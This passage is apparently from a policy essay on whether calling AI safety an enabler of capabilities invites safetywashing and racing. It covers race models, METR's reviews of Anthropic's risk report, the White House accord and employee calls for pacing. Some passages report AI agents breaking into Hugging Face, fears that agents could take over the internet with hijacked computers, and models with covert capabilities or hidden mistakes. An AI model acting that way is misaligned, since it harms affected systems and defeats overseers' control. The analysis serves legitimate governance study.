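Presenting safety as an enabler of capabilities makes safetywashing easier because it encourages people to look for safety in whatever improves the product. If every improvement counts, a company could describe faster code suggestions as safety work, arguing that tired programmers make mistakes. AE Studio doesn't define safety this loosely, but the research it most wants governments to support, alignment work that also improves capabilities, is the hardest to tell apart from ordinary product development.

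Suppose a government gives $1 million to each of ten projects that promise to make AI both safer and more capable. If companies would have paid for six of them anyway because the results are profitable, the government has spent $10 million to get four projects that would not otherwise have happened, or $2.5 million each. The $6 million for the other projects frees up the companies' own money, which they may spend on capabilities. Requiring projects to improve capabilities makes the problem worse, since the more a technique improves a product, the more likely a company is to fund it without help.

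Some of this waste is avoidable. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and officials could give more weight to benchmarks where that correlation is low. Officials could also ask applicants to test the same model with and without their technique, so that gains from using a bigger model aren't mistaken for gains from the technique.

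There is also a reasonable case for subsidising some profitable research. If rivals can copy a discovery cheaply, the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit, so it may not do the research even though the industry would gain. A grant could then pay for safety work that nobody would otherwise do. But applicants should have to show that this applies to their work, and a technique's popularity with customers doesn't show that.

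### When work is both

Defenders of the enabler frame reply that a property can be both a safety property and a capability. It would be absurd to stop calling an agent's honesty about failure a safety property just because customers like it. adamk and colleagues agree that safety and capabilities overlap. They would ideally like a training method that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, which is close to what AE Studio hopes for. For now, they want safety researchers to work on the problems that more capable models won't solve by themselves and leave the rest to capability researchers.

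Overlap alone is therefore not evidence of safetywashing. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would still do the work if it earned nothing, and whether the work reduces a risk that training ever larger models (scaling) would leave in place. The table gives a rough example of each combination of answers.

| | Scaling leaves the risk in place | Scaling reduces the risk anyway |
|---|---|---|
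| **The developer would do it for nothing** | Blocking help with biological weapons | Giving away a tool that catches factual errors |
| **The developer does it for the revenue** | Stopping jailbreaks that embarrass business customers | Getting more exam questions right |

The question about risk matters more for deciding whether to call something safety work. Stopping jailbreaks counts even if the developer does it purely for money. The question about revenue helps decide how much credit or public money the developer deserves. Outsiders can rarely answer it with confidence, because the answer depends on what a company would have done in other circumstances, and the company has a reason to give a flattering account. The best evidence is work a company kept up while it was losing business, such as Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons.

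These questions help in assessing a common argument that capability work is itself good for safety. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Daniel Castro argued that more capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding software flaws, testing safeguards and studying how models work. He wrote that keeping AI less capable might limit both some risks and the tools for managing them.

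Castro is right that such tools exist, since OpenAI's models helped the company find holes in its training barriers. But that benefit came from how OpenAI chose to use its models. Companies are unlikely to spend billions training a model that earns nothing, even if it is an excellent safety tool, and a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contained more of the knowledge needed to attack computer systems, with a correlation of −86% between capability and safety scores. Castro also accepts that capability and safety can move in different directions. A company that calls a new model a contribution to safety should therefore say how much of the model's time it spends on safety tasks and what those tasks have achieved.

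### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also get credit for safety when its models are merely too weak to do much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Its other claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. Anthropic also says it could be wrong, since the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might notice more often that they are being tested, and their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

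METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and that the company's methods might not detect a higher risk.

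A model can be more dangerous than its predecessor without being any less aligned. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one of every 1,000 important tasks and has a 1% chance of getting away with it. It then succeeds in one task in 100,000. If its successor attempts harm just as often but gets away with half of its attempts, it succeeds in one task in 2,000, which is fifty times as often.

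Limited capability therefore does badly on the question about scaling, since the protection disappears as models scale. That doesn't make Anthropic guilty of safetywashing, because it openly put limited capabilities at the start of its argument. But quoting only the "low" rating as proof that the company's safety work had succeeded would mislead people.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. It did neither, and they say its comments didn't change their conclusions.

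METR had much more access for its work in November, but Anthropic removed more of the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

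Keeping research methods secret may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it also protects Anthropic's lead, so the reason for secrecy could be safety, business or both. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more without seeing the evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't a meaningful one because it is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. People also move between Anthropic and METR. Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI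 companies accountable* that he was joining METR, though he also accused every leading AI company of underinvesting in safety.

The ties are a good reason for caution, but a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish doubts about the company's evidence, as METR did. Gyges has a stronger point about authority, because METR can report that an argument is weak but can't make Anthropic fix it.

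### The White House accord

The question of who checks the companies came up again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump met the heads of the main American AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

The accord is one page long. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". The agreement's scope and enforcement were unclear when Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) first reported it in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump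 told reporters that the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the agreement to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

Those present disagreed about what the accord had achieved. David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who had signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Basu notes that the text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for something stronger.

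The day before the companies signed, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in which experts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. This is safetywashing in the public relations sense. It may fairly describe the companies' motives, but a company can want good publicity and still submit to a proper audit.

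The accord does reasonably well on the question about scaling, because more capable models won't audit their own developers, and an outside evaluator who sees a problem early could prevent serious harm. It is harder to say whether the companies would do the work if it earned them nothing. Amodei had promised embedded outside evaluators earlier in September, so Anthropic can't have made that commitment because of the accord. For the other signatories, useful evidence would be audits they had not planned, published findings that embarrass them, and releases they postpone because an auditor objects.

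Jensen Huang, who sat beside Trump at the meeting, said that trust and innovation are not in conflict and that "Safety is how trust is earned." Raimondo made a version of this argument in 2024, and it may well be true over many years. But a company can also gain trust by signing a document before anyone has inspected its systems. Until the audits take place, the accord is a promise to do safety work, and Amodei's description of it is more accurate than Sacks's.

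## Whether the claim encourages companies to race

The White House accord calls for audits but sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Some critics think the enabler frame has helped to make that speed respectable. Their charge has four steps:

1. Safety makes AI more capable and more trusted, so it makes a company more competitive.
2. The leading company can therefore present its lead as evidence of safety, and extending the lead as safety work.
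3. Its rivals can say the same about catching up, so nobody has a reason to hold back.
4. Dangerous systems therefore arrive sooner, and people have less time to make them safe.

It is a mistake to treat a company's lead as evidence of its safety. Even if safety always helped companies compete, one could lead because it had more chips, just as a restaurant can be full because it is cheap rather than clean.

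Redwood Research sets out a better argument for leaders. A developer that can already progress quickly gains less from each further increase in speed, so it can give up more speed for safety. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker than it looks, because advances reach rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. A leader can make this argument without presenting safety as serving capabilities, because the argument is only that a leader can bear the delay safety causes.

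### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

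Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and that their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The other team can beat that by setting its safety just below 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4. Its payoff from letting the leader win is only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts its safety and overtakes.

To stay in front, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 0.3. The other team could now win only with a safety level below 0.2. That is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it gives up. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, if Δ is the gap in capability, the winner's safety is

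$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Case | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.4 | 60% |
| Enmity doubles to 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The lead doubles to 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 0.8 | 20% |

The last row supports AE Studio. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, teams gain less from shortcuts and the leader can take more care. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommended directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. If safety did not slow teams down at all, both would choose total safety and the race would be harmless, so the no-tradeoff claim is dangerous in this model only if it is false.

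The model also partly supports companies that want to lead, since a bigger lead makes the winner safer. But the lead may not grow when everyone speeds up. If the leader's capability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and its rival's from 0.5 to 0.8, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the safety level is μ/(en), where μ is the highest capability a team could have, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. The chance of disaster is one minus the safety level, so with μ = 0.8 and e = 0.5, it is 20% with two teams and 68% with five.

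### Which developer to help

In a later model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the size of the safety tax vary. Developers buy computing and divide it between safety and performance. If X is the computing a developer spends on safety and p is its system's performance, the odds that it avoids a disaster are

$$s = \frac{A\,X^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

A and α describe how much safety a developer gets from the computing it uses for safety, and θ describes how performance affects safety. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and doubles its performance without using more computing for safety. The odds halve if θ is 1, lowering the chance to 82%, and double if θ is −1, raising it to 95%. Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low or even negative in markets where only safe products do well, such as driverless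 cars.

The strong form of the enabler frame amounts to saying that all advanced AI is like driverless cars, in which case closely matched developers would stay safe. But where θ is high, which Jensen and colleagues think more likely, close rivals neglect safety. A government that wants to reduce the danger should then subsidise the more productive developer, so that it can win without neglecting safety.

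That result gives only limited support to a leader that calls its lead a safety measure, because the same researchers found that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. Subsidies reliably helped only when the difference was large. The researchers call a developer "safety-conscious" if it believes safety is expensive. A developer that wrongly believes safety is cheap will think too early that it has done enough, so sincere belief in the no-tradeoff claim could be a hazard.

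### How cheaper safety can increase risk

Even if safety becomes cheaper, companies may respond by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains this using the safety-performance tradeoff model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Suppose researchers find an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Each company could release the same system as before with less danger, or a more powerful system with the same danger. Because its rivals face the same choice, competition can push them all towards the more powerful system, so that the danger doesn't fall.

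In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe applied similar reasoning to states racing for risky technologies. They found that when rivals aren't yet using the most dangerous technology, the benefit of safety improvements can shrink or reverse because states respond by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation.

An invented example shows when each result occurs. A company can release a cautious version of its AI or a powerful one. It counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and losing the race as a loss of 40. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise loses the race half the time, so its expected loss is 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 40 = 24. The powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise loses the race a fifth of the time, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 40 = 26.4. The company therefore releases the cautious version.

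Safety researchers now halve the powerful version's chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%. Its expected loss falls to 17.2, so the company switches to it, and the company's chance of disaster doubles from 5% to 10%.

| Loss from losing the race | Danger of the powerful version | Version released | Actual chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | Cautious | 5% |
| 40 | 10% | Powerful | 10% |
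| 40 | 2% | Powerful | 2% |
| 60 | 20% | Powerful | 20% |
| 60 | 10% | Powerful | 10% |

Safety research backfires here if it leads a cautious company to release a powerful version it had avoided, and the safety improvement is too small to offset the added risk. The research helps if the improvement is very large, or if the company cares so much about winning that it would have released the powerful version anyway.

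Modeling Cooperation describes a similar condition, in which companies already operate near the highest performance they can practically reach. These companies have no room to take more risk, so better safety methods always reduce the danger. The announcement adds that total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is very unlikely in practice. Extra risk-taking would more plausibly offset part of the safety benefit than outweigh it.

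The delays of 2026 suggest that some AI companies do have room to take more risk. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos models until their cyber safeguards were ready, so better safeguards would presumably have led to an earlier release. An earlier release isn't necessarily bad, since people build safeguards partly so they can use a technology. But the public then benefits less than tests of the safeguards alone would suggest.

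### Drivers, pilots and AI companies

The usual evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example, traces the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The essay reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR racing.

The evidence for ordinary drivers is much weaker. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found that the laws saved lives. They found no significant sign that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. Commuters have less reason to speed up than racing drivers do, because going slightly faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a minute or two.

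The essay explains the difference with a model of a single AI company. Let S be the amount of safety work outsiders have done and C the level of capability the company chooses. The arithmetic below uses a survival probability of e^(−C/S), which fits the essay's description. The company's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, where k is how much better it thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

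$$(C + k)\,e^{-C/S}$$

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. With k = 1, the chance of catastrophe is:

| Safety work (S) | If capability has no limit | If the company can't use capability above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 39% |
| 8 | 58% | 22% |
| 20 | 61% | 10% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because it leads the company to build something it otherwise wouldn't. The same happened with aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying regularly, there was little more to gain from recklessness, so further improvements made each flight much safer.

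AI companies today probably resemble racing drivers more than airline pilots, since a slightly better model can win many customers and nobody knows how much more useful AI could become. The essay suggests that RLHF may already have led to risk compensation, by making models reliable enough for companies to feel comfortable releasing more capable ones, but its writer doesn't know how large the effect is in AI. The comparison with cars is also imperfect because a reckless driver risks his own life, while an AI company endangers many other people.

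The discussion so far concerns real safety work, but a mistaken belief about safety is worse. If the company in the model thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has, then at S = 2 it chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39% to 78%. An exaggerated message about safety could cause this kind of harm if the people who decide on releases believed it.

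### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition pushes others to copy it. He says the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He expects rivals to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and he expects detailed public risk reports to improve outside oversight.

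Amodei describes recruitment most fully. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and when one joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly and in many places at once.

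This mechanism doesn't require the no-tradeoff claim. An expensive practice can spread if good engineers care about it so much that losing them would hurt a rival more than copying the practice. But it works best for practices that recruits can see and admire. A pledge to publish risk reports is easier to mention in a job interview than careful separation of test servers.

Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, which is directly relevant to the charge of racing. But he thinks the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front, so a company could give up some of its lead without losing all its influence.

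His evidence is mostly his own experience. He doesn't name the practices that spread through recruits or the companies that copied them.

An experiment gives him some independent support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into two-player races. Each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

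The researchers had expected higher risk to make people more careful, but unsafe choices were about as common at 60% risk as at 90%. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. For players who were level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, while a safe move made people more likely to switch to safety. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

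So both good and bad examples may spread, and a rival's lead can provoke recklessness. These findings are only suggestive, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the patterns after their planned tests had found nothing. The players also risked only their own winnings and had no investors.

### Practices that spread and promises that weakened

Something like a race to the top seems to have happened with safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to adopt them. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the dates don't distinguish its influence from that of political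 pressure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. It finds limited evidence on how well these measures work over the long term, and warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals.

Competition has weakened some of the same policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI's safeguards still depend partly on how careful its rivals are.

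Anthropic made a larger change to its policy, which originally committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced this pledge with more flexible responses, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. The policy warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

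That could be true. In Armstrong's and Jensen's models, a careful team that drops out leaves the race to the others. But it fits poorly with the theory that the leader raises everyone else's standards, because here the companies slowest to take precautions led the leader to lower its own. A weakened promise can also set an example. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

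### The prize for coming first

Companies would have strong reasons to hurry even if nobody had said that safety serves capabilities. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, September 2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on expanding AI would exceed $7 trillion over the next five years. Spread evenly, that is about $1.4 trillion a year. If investors want an 8% return, leaving one year's spending idle for a month would cost them roughly $9 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were also under pressure to keep offering better models, because they were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and had to stop customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download and run.

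The economist Li Gan tries to separate the causes of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, three companies compete during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With the chosen inputs, the companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

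Gan then removes the causes one at a time. Removing the contest for commercial leadership first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, although the contest accounts for 65% when Gan averages over the order of removal. More safety work wouldn't make up for the speed. If every company kept racing but raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. A company that slowed down alone would get much less benefit than it would from a common rule, because its rivals would slow only partly. Audits like those in the White House accord could reduce the risk, but they wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed.

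These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The finding that the contest matters most therefore depends partly on the speed Gan assumed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

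### Cause, excuse or accompaniment

The order of events suggests that the enabler frame has mostly accompanied the race. AE Studio, for example, chose its "clean energy" message to suit a race already under way.

Safety also isn't the usual excuse for speed. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) writes that the standard argument against restrictions is now that the United States would lose to China. He calls this argument "a self-serving con" and cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5% of the world's AI computing power. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, isn't neutral, because he is on the board of a group that funds political campaigns for AI regulation. But his description fits what politicians and executives had been saying that month.

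Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is also evidence against the charge. It feared falling behind, a reason that holds only if safety work slows a company down. A company that believed otherwise could keep a promise to pause until its protections were ready, because it wouldn't expect to fall behind while preparing them. People inside the companies don't seem convinced that speed is safe, either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that employees keep asking themselves whether they should stop, though he is a critic and may hear mainly from the worried ones.

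People sometimes use the claim to excuse racing. Huang's line about a "false choice" supports his advice to run fast, because anyone who accepts that the choice is false has no reason to slow down for dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

The claim could also cause some racing, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps identify when. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high, because then neither firm wants to risk its future profits. In between, both are stable, so each firm may race or hold back, depending on which it expects the other to do.

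A message could matter in that middle range. If executives came to believe that capable systems are more or less automatically safe, they would see less danger in racing and expect their rivals to see less too. But Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, so real advances of the kind AE Studio wants could slow the race. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the least risk when nobody knows anyone's capability, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other's moves.

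No available evidence shows that a company sped up because AI safety was presented as serving capabilities. Such evidence could come from internal documents in which executives cited the safety benefits of leading when they approved an earlier release or a larger training run. Until it appears, the rewards of coming first are enough to explain most of the racing.

A leading company that says its lead serves safety can make the claim testable by announcing how many months of that lead it would give up, and in what circumstances. Anthropic's record in February 2026 is mixed. It gave up part of its lead by beginning to hold back Mythos, but it also withdrew its general promise to stop.

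## Whether the claim weakens the case for a pause

A company that promises to give up some of its lead in an emergency accepts that slowing down can make AI safer. Critics fear that the enabler frame will convince people that it can't, and that those people will then oppose both a pause (a temporary halt to development) and pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it). Whether the frame gives people a good reason to oppose these measures depends on which of the four claims they accept.

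### What each claim implies about waiting

Suppose a company has an AI that could help doctors diagnose rare diseases. Training it to admit uncertainty has made its diagnoses more accurate. But the company can't yet tell whether the AI hides its mistakes, and its researchers think they need two years to develop a way to check.

One director says, "Safety work made this product better, so safety and speed go together. Release it now." Another says, "Hospitals won't keep using it unless it's safe, and we can't tell whether it is. Wait two years." They agree on every fact. The first director assumes that because one safeguard was profitable, all of them will be, including one that doesn't exist yet. This is the no-tradeoff claim. The second director relies on the precondition claim.

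A little algebra shows where each claim matters. Let V be the value of AI's benefits if the technology turns out safe, and L the harm if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that it turns out safe if developers go ahead now, q the chance if they wait, and d the benefits people lose through the delay. Waiting is better on average when

$$(q - p)(V + L) > q\,d$$

If the no-tradeoff claim is true, developers can do all the safety work they should at full speed. Waiting then adds nothing, so q equals p and the left side is zero. The market claim also weakens the case for a pause, because a delay can add little if competition already supplies enough safety. The precondition claim strengthens the case, because if unsafe AI brings no lasting benefits, all of V depends on getting safety right, and a better chance of that is worth some delay. The overlap claim doesn't affect the case either way, because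 knowing that some safeguards improve performance doesn't tell us whether the missing ones need time.

In these invented examples, V is 100, d is 10 and p is 70%:

| Chance of safe AI after waiting (q) | Harm if AI is unsafe (L) | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 9 | Wait |
| 75% | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | Go ahead |
| 75% | 300 | 20 | 7.5 | Wait |
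| 70% | 300 | 0 | 7 | Go ahead |

The precondition claim therefore supports waiting only if researchers can use the time well. Someone who talks only about securing AI's benefits leaves out L, which makes the case for waiting look weaker than it is.

The no-tradeoff claim still leaves some reasons to slow down, since workers and governments might need time to adapt even to perfectly safe AI. It also weakens a common objection to regulation. If making AI safe doesn't slow development, a law that requires safety won't either, unless legislators write the law badly.

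### "To realize AI's potential"

In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies used the precondition claim to argue for the ability to slow down. The idea already had support inside Anthropic. In March, Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith had argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for "building the brakes", an option to restrain AI if evidence shows that safety requires it. He accepted that restraint could delay AI's benefits. In June, two of his colleagues proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

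The employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would outgrow people's ability to understand or control AI. They wrote that "to realize AI's potential", society might need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

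Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, attacked the phrase about potential as a framing device that presents AI as a good thing in need of a little extra care. He thinks AI is more like an explosive. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed, expressed a similar reservation in comments that appear in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, which he stressed was a very approximate guess, and thought that avoiding catastrophe was a more pressing reason to slow down than securing the benefits. In the formula's terms, both men wanted more attention to L.

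Mowshowitz thought Soares was too harsh. He defended the vagueness because it let people sign who disagreed about how bad the danger was. That explains the wording, but readers could still misunderstand it. Soares suspected that they would take "emerging risks" to mean AI that breaks into other companies, while many signatories meant AI that escapes human control for good. Some signatories made their meaning clear in public comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces 70 of these comments, copied on the day of publication. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race", and Michael Tontchev of Meta compared facing a rogue superintelligence to a game of chess that people would certainly lose.

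Others argued from AI's benefits. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that AI's potential "won't come to fruition without proper regulation". Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, made the opposite mistake to the no-tradeoff claim when he wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medical research, some people will die because of a slowdown, and an honest supporter of slowing down should admit it.

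Some people took the employees' request as a call to slow down, even though it opened with AI's potential. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) described it as a request to slow AI development until people can be sure of controlling it, which is more than the employees asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders went further still in August, when he called the mechanism they wanted "a pause button", quoted their warning about control, and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. These are only two readers, but neither concluded that AI's promise was a reason to hurry.

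### The arguments from September to December

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

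He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

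He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in it because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then so weak, in his view, that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He believes the difference between q and p in the formula was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

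Amodei therefore relies on the precondition claim and rejects the no-tradeoff claim. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is closer to the no-tradeoff claim. Developers can keep their positions relative to each other if they all slow equally. Even then, companies would wait longer for the revenue from better models, and patients would wait longer for any cures. The American lead would also shrink unless China slowed too.

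Jensen Huang made his remark about a "false choice" at a Salesforce conference on 15 September, where Amodei also spoke. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Huang also argued that companies could solve safety problems themselves, without new laws or an industry-wide slowdown. In its stronger sense, Huang's remark is the no-tradeoff claim, and his trust in companies is close to the market claim that Mark Zuckerberg made the same day. Huang makes an exception for products that a company notices are unsafe, but this doesn't address Amodei's worry that a company might notice dangers too late.

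Amodei also said at the conference that companies were using perhaps only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If that is right, a pause would sacrifice less value than people assume, because businesses could keep finding uses for the models they already have. It would still delay anything that requires a better model.

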